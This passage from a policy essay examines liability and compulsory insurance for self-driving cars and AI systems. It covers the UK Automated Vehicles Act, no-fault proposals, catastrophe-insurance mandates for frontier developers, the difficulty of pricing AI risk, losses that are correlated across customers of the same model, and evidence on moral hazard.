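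The insurer may now have to work out why the software failed, but it can hire engineers, and the cyclist does not have to wait for the answer. This is the Act's main advantage over the 1930 rules. She also receives full compensation for pain and suffering, unlike under American no-fault laws, and can still sue the manufacturer herself. Compensation for property damage is capped at the same limit as under compulsory motor cover.

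The Act makes the owner liable for an uninsured car only if the car was exempt from compulsory insurance, as some public vehicles are. If a private owner has failed to insure, the cyclist has no claim under the Act and must rely on the general law.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps this system but changes which crashes it covers. It abolishes the list and applies the insurer's liability to vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. A car will count as driving itself when an authorised feature is engaged, which should be easier to establish after a crash than whether anyone needed to monitor the car. The insurer will be liable if an insured person was using the vehicle.

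Each authorised vehicle will also have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. This company must be of good financial standing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. That should help insurers, whose right to recover money from the company is worth little if it is insolvent. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the Act gives the person in the driving seat immunity from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. Civil claims by other road users still go to the insurer under the 2018 Act.

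Most of this is not yet in force. The government's online text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the changes to insurers' liability as prospective. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that much of the Act still depended on further regulations. The main exception is a permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus services, which began on 15 May 2026.

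No such service was running in London yet that autumn. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September, but every car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey. Popa (2026) explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies had used the older licensing route for private hire cars. Because the driver has to monitor the car, a crash would seem to fall under the ordinary rules of driver's fault rather than the 2018 Act. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that fully autonomous passenger services existed in several American and Chinese cities but had not yet launched anywhere in Europe. Britain has therefore worked out its scheme in detail but has little evidence of how quickly insurers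 pay or how often they recover the money.

### No-fault schemes for self-driving cars

American scholars start from a different problem, which is that liability for crashes in every US state depends to some extent on the driver's negligence, and a fully autonomous car has no driver. An injured person would have to sue the manufacturer and prove a defect, which usually means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For software, that could require expensive expert evidence.

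Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed a plan, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, that would remove the need for such proof (summarised in Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, 2024). It would begin once a quarter of all registered vehicles could do all the driving themselves, at least within a limited area. Manufacturers would then pay for all bodily injuries, unless the victim's own negligence had contributed substantially. Owners would still buy conventional insurance for property damage and theft.

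Like the Keeton-O'Connell plan, this proposal compensates victims regardless of fault, but it is closer to workers' compensation because the manufacturer pays instead of the insurer of the car in which the victim was riding.

Who pays also affects safety. Weil and colleagues object that no-fault insurance weakens the incentive to prevent injuries. This criticism is fair if the victim's insurer pays and has no claim against the manufacturer, but it has much less force against Abraham and Rabin, under whose proposal manufacturers would bear the cost of the injuries. Matthew Wansley would go further and hold self-driving car companies liable for every crash, even when the other party was at fault. The companies would then have reason to make every safety improvement that costs less than the crashes it prevents.

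The law professor Tracy Pearl has proposed a compensation fund for victims of self-driving cars. Anderson and Brown, whose work Weil and colleagues also describe, suggest a fund that would let injured people bypass the courts and product liability law. Their alternative is to hold the car to the standard of a reasonable human driver, so a victim could win by showing that such a driver would have avoided the crash.

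Some scholars worry more about making manufacturers pay too much. Mark Geistfeld would protect them from claims over design defects during the transition to self-driving cars if testing showed that a car was at least twice as safe as conventional ones and the company warned buyers of the remaining risks. If he is right that liability could delay safer cars, a generous compensation scheme might lead to more deaths. But a person injured by a car that passed the test would lose the most promising ground for a claim against its maker, so the proposal would also need first-party cover or a compensation fund.

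### Mandates for AI in general

Outside transport, the argument for mandatory insurance is as much about preventing harm as paying for it. The legal scholar Anat Lior argues that insurance can serve as a form of regulation. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers, set conditions and charge careless customers more. Car insurers already do some of this by offering advice and discounts for safer driving.

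Lior thinks companies should be mainly responsible for buying insurance, at least at first. Charging the developer of a self-driving car higher premiums might make the car safer, but charging a passenger more cannot, because the passenger does not control it. The British government made no such argument for compulsory motor insurance in 1930. Lior's case depends on whether insurers could judge an AI developer's safety practices as well as they judge a driver's record.

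Weil and colleagues argue that mandatory insurance for AI developers or deployers could guarantee victims a minimum of financial protection, much as mandatory car insurance does. Their report concerns American law and was written by researchers at several institutions, including the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. Three of the seven authors work for a Japanese insurer or its research laboratory.

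They would impose strict liability for some AI harms and require insurance only for certain applications. They are most concerned about cyberattacks and AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own to reach a user's goal.

Their clearest example of a judgment-proof wrongdoer is a terrorist group that uses an AI system to build a weapon. The group would be liable, but a court could probably not reach enough of its assets to compensate the victims. Terrorists would ignore a requirement for users to insure, so any compulsory cover would have to fall on the developer or provider. The 1930 Act offers a partial precedent, because it also applied to an owner who let somebody else use the car. However, a developer may have millions of users, who would be harder to vet than one person borrowing a car.

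The authors note that the case for compulsory insurance is much weaker when the likely defendant is a rich corporation, which could pay a modest award that many drivers could not. A manufacturer can also spread its losses across a fleet without an insurer. This suggests that a mandate makes most sense for businesses like the courier firm, and for harms so large that even a rich developer could not pay. The authors accept that some catastrophes might cost hundreds of billions of dollars and exceed what insurers can cover. For these uninsurable risks, they propose larger punitive damages, which a court could impose after smaller accidents to make developers take the greater danger seriously.

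### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has favoured existing liability law over new safety rules. In October 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, supported making developers pay for unsafe products. Legal experts told Eastland that current law might not be strong enough. Courts have few precedents on how careful AI companies must be, and it is unsettled whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent causes harm. To require insurance, Congress or a state would have to settle that last question too, because it would need to decide who must hold the policy.

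The following month the administration softened its position on cyber incidents. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that on 12 November the administration's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next twelve months, and possibly longer, to encourage companies to report serious incidents. The advice appears to concern action by regulators, not lawsuits by injured people. It could eventually help insurers, which have little claims history for AI, but only if the agencies share the companies' reports.

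## Objections to the motor model and the evidence on them

When motor cover became compulsory in Britain, insurers had a generation of claims to work from, much more than AI insurers have now. People who have studied compulsory AI insurance disagree about whether the shortage of claims data rules out a mandate, and about whom a mandate should cover.

Insurance Europe, a federation of 39 national insurance associations, opposes a mandate. It argued in January 2025 that compulsory insurance works only in mature markets with similar risks, enough data, competition, insurers willing to sell the cover, and enough reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves). The federation thinks AI doesn't meet these conditions because the term covers so many products and uses. It also points out that motor insurance relies on vehicle registers, and that no comparable register of AI operators exists.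 Its members have an interest in opposing a mandate because they want to keep choosing which risks to cover.

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, accept a duty to insure only where an activity could cause serious damage and the person liable might be insolvent. They criticise the European Parliament's 2020 resolution for requiring insurance for every high-risk system. For example, the EU's draft AI Act classed systems that screen job applicants as high-risk because they may threaten people's dignity, but such a system is unlikely to bankrupt its operator.

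They would also let operators offer other financial security, such as a bank guarantee, a bond or their own reserves. If only insurance met the requirement, insurers would become "de facto licensors of AI", able to keep a technology off the market by declining to cover it. Morrison had the same worry about poor drivers. Motor insurers also understood cars far better than anyone yet understands AI agents.

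Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a mandate, but one very different from the motor model. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, which did not fund the research. He rejects a broad, shallow mandate, under which many AI developers and users would each carry about $100 million of cover. Under this mandate, insurers would compete, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in.

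Trout would instead require a few developers of the most advanced models to carry $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. His precedent is nuclear power. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposed making developers strictly liable for such events, up to a limit, and protecting everyone else from liability.

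He doubts that ordinary insurers would offer so much cover. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own, and threaten to make insurers pool the risk if the developers did not form one.

### Can AI defendants pay?

A small business can be as judgment-proof as a driver. Faure and Li describe a restaurant robot that drops its plates on a customer. The owner can probably pay for a ruined dress, but severe burns might cost more than the restaurant is worth. The courier firm with the delivery robot is in a similar position.

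As Weil and colleagues noted, the comparison with drivers is much weaker for the largest developers. In mid-2025 Trout asked which AI developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, his estimate of the most that insurers could cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, with annualised revenues of about $30 million and $100 million, would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because investors might have put in more money or pulled out. The start-ups' finances change quickly, so his answers for them may already be out of date.

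In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, the largest copyright settlement in history according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet. It also cites reports that OpenAI can get only about $300 million of cover, about a fifth of what Anthropic is paying without insurance.

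In 2024 Trout treated developers' inability to pay as a main reason for mandating insurance. A year later he concluded, to his surprise, that other problems mattered more, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the temptation to leave costly safety research to competitors. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

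I find this plausible, but it also weakens the case for relying on premiums.

If a $20 billion reserve would not change a developer's conduct, a premium probably would not either. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. His mandate would have to work mainly through the insurer's other activities, such as inspecting developers, setting conditions and paying for safety research.

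Trout would not let developers insure through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive has little reason to restrain its owner. Faure and Li would accept captives and reserves if someone checked that they were adequate. They point out that BP had no insurance cover for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but still paid enormous sums. If the aim is to pay victims, BP's money is as good as an insurer's. The British Act of 1930 likewise accepted a deposit instead of a policy.

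### Can insurers price the risk?

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how many claims to expect from a given number of customers. McDonald could calculate this for cars in the 1950s, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

The records that do exist are small and lopsided. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported in October on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that use AI but don't develop it barely appear in the study. A list of incidents also omits the number of systems in use, so insurers can't calculate an incident rate from it alone. And they can learn almost nothing from copyright suits against developers about how often a delivery robot will injure someone.

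American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). This figure measures the number of lawsuits, not how much insurers will have to pay.

Some AI losses are also hard to see because insurers often record them as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, as Hinton (2026) explains in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet it is not among the top twenty categories in insurance claims. However, Allianz also describes confirmed losses as relatively low.

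Most cover for AI is "silent", meaning that an older policy covers the loss because nobody thought to exclude it. Insurers are now writing exclusions. According to CSIS, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies by April 2026, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions that year. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described them spreading through general and professional liability policies. An approved exclusion lets an insurer withdraw cover, but some insurers may not do so.

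Specialist insurers, by contrast, are adding cover for AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several products that expressly cover hallucination (a model's false statements), copyright infringement, bias and leaks of sensitive information. But CSIS puts the highest limits at $25–50 million per customer. Even Trout's shallow mandate would require at least twice that, and his deep one at least forty times as much. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data, standards and catastrophe models.

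Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that insurers would struggle to tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout recounts that they expect insurers to base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and sector. A developer that spent heavily on safety might then pay the same as a careless competitor.

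Trout replies that insurers have other tools. Cyber insurers often refuse cover to companies that do not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and an AI insurer could require protections against malicious instructions. Crude premiums might also discourage companies from deploying risky systems so widely, even if they did not make each system safer.

He also argues that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but the industry's loss ratio, the share of premiums it paid out in claims, was only 32.4%. This is good evidence that cyber insurers could survive a bad year, but poor evidence that they charged the right price, since Trout treats a ratio below 40% as a sign of overpricing. It also does not address Schwarcz and Wolff's point about telling customers apart.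 CSIS concludes, much as they do, that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

Insurers have less time to learn from AI claims than from motor claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so past claims may involve systems that nobody uses any more. They propose pricing policies partly on tests of the system itself. This could work for faults that testers know to look for, and it would give insurers of small deployers a better basis for pricing than the customer's turnover.

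### Are losses independent?

The earlier example of 10,000 motor policies, each with a 1% chance of a £200 claim, assumed that one crash does not make another more likely. Suppose instead that the policies cover 10,000 businesses using the same AI model, and that all of them claim if the model has a certain fault and none claim otherwise. If the chance of the fault is 1% a year, the expected number of claims is still 100. But the insurer now faces no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other.

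The standard deviation rises from about 10 to 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995. A £2 premium from each customer still covers the average loss, but it raises only £20,000 a year, and a year in which the fault occurs costs £2 million. The insurer would need 100 years of premiums to pay for that, and the fault could occur in the first year.

Real losses will usually fall between these extremes. If *n* is the number of policies, *p* the chance of a claim and *ρ* the correlation between any two policies, the variance of the number of claims is

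*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

| Correlation between any two policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 |
| 1 | 100 | about 995 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation as large as the expected number of claims. Selling more policies barely changes this. With a million customers and the same correlation, the insurer would expect 10,000 claims, and the standard deviation would be about 9,950.

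There is reason to expect some correlation between AI losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic and thinks no insurer has yet priced it credibly.

Many smaller losses are probably close to independent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* treats hallucination, bias and several other risks as often independent from one deployment to the next, with the policy limit capping each loss. Two lawyers may use the same model, but one filing an invented citation does not cause the other to do so, and each has a chance to check the model's output. Motor losses could become less independent as cars begin to drive themselves, because one software update can put the same fault in a whole fleet.

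Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers for now. This would protect insurers, but under a mandate it would leave victims unpaid after the kind of failure that hurts the most people. Parliament stopped British motor insurers from using many policy restrictions against victims in 1934 for a similar reason. If an AI mandate copied that rule, someone other than insurers would need to bear the largest losses. CSIS, like Trout and colleagues, proposes government support for those losses.

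The narrow mandate does not solve this by pooling either, because there are far too few frontier developers for their losses to average out, and a catastrophe at one could exhaust the fund. Its insurer would have to rely on capital, reinsurance and close knowledge of each developer. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's nuclear plants, employs engineers who inspect the plants regularly, and it adjusts premiums based on their findings. AI models change much faster than reactors, so AI inspectors would have a harder job.

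### Does cover make people careless?

Insurance Europe also warns that a mandate could create moral hazard. Researchers have looked for it in American road deaths, with conflicting results.

In the mid-1980s the US Department of Transportation compared states with and without no-fault insurance and found no clear sign that no-fault had made the roads more dangerous. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia reached a different conclusion in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They studied all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault. Because states with many uninsured drivers differ from others in many other ways, they used changes in the law to isolate the effect of insurance (an instrumental-variables design). They found that wider insurance led to more traffic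 deaths, and that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%.

In *No-Fault Insurance and Automobile Accidents* (2008), Paul Heaton and Eric Helland re-examined whether no-fault insurance affects fatal accidents and found no significant effect.

The timing of the laws may explain some of the disagreement. Many states adopted no-fault in the early 1970s, shortly before fuel shortages and a national speed limit changed how Americans drove, and such changes can easily hide or exaggerate an effect of 6%. The studies also measure somewhat different effects. No-fault removes part of a driver's liability, whereas a liability mandate leaves the liability in place and makes an insurer pay. Cohen and Dehejia's result on insuring more drivers is therefore the most relevant to an AI mandate, but it assumes that compulsory-insurance laws affected deaths only by increasing the number of insured drivers. That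 assumption would fail for a state that also tightened enforcement in the same year.

None of these studies can settle how companies would behave. Insured drivers still have a reason to be careful, because they may die in a crash. A software company's managers usually lack that reason, since they are rarely near the accident. But an insurer can study a large company far more closely than it can watch a driver.

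Insurance can even lead a company with few assets to take more care. Suppose the courier firm is worth £50,000 and has a 1% chance a year of causing a £500,000 injury, which a £2,000 sensor would prevent. The expected harm is £5,000, so the sensor is worth buying. But without insurance the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is £500 and it has no financial reason to spend £2,000. If it must insure, and the insurer charges £5,000 for this risk without the sensor and nothing with it, the firm will buy the sensor. If the insurer cannot tell whether the sensor works and charges everyone the same, the firm saves nothing by installing it. The effect on safety therefore depends heavily on whether Schwarcz and Wolff are right about pricing.

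Trout expects the best results from specialised insurers and mutuals, whose members have reason to watch each other. His strongest example is the nuclear industry. Members of the industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Nuclear operators also faced a powerful public regulator, so it is hard to tell how much of their caution came from insurance.

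A single specialised insurer could also have a reason to hold back safety improvements. Under fault liability, courts often judge a company by the normal practice of its industry. An insurer that covered every leading developer could limit its payments by keeping that standard low, and might avoid research that would raise it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, because low standards would not then reduce the insurer's payments.
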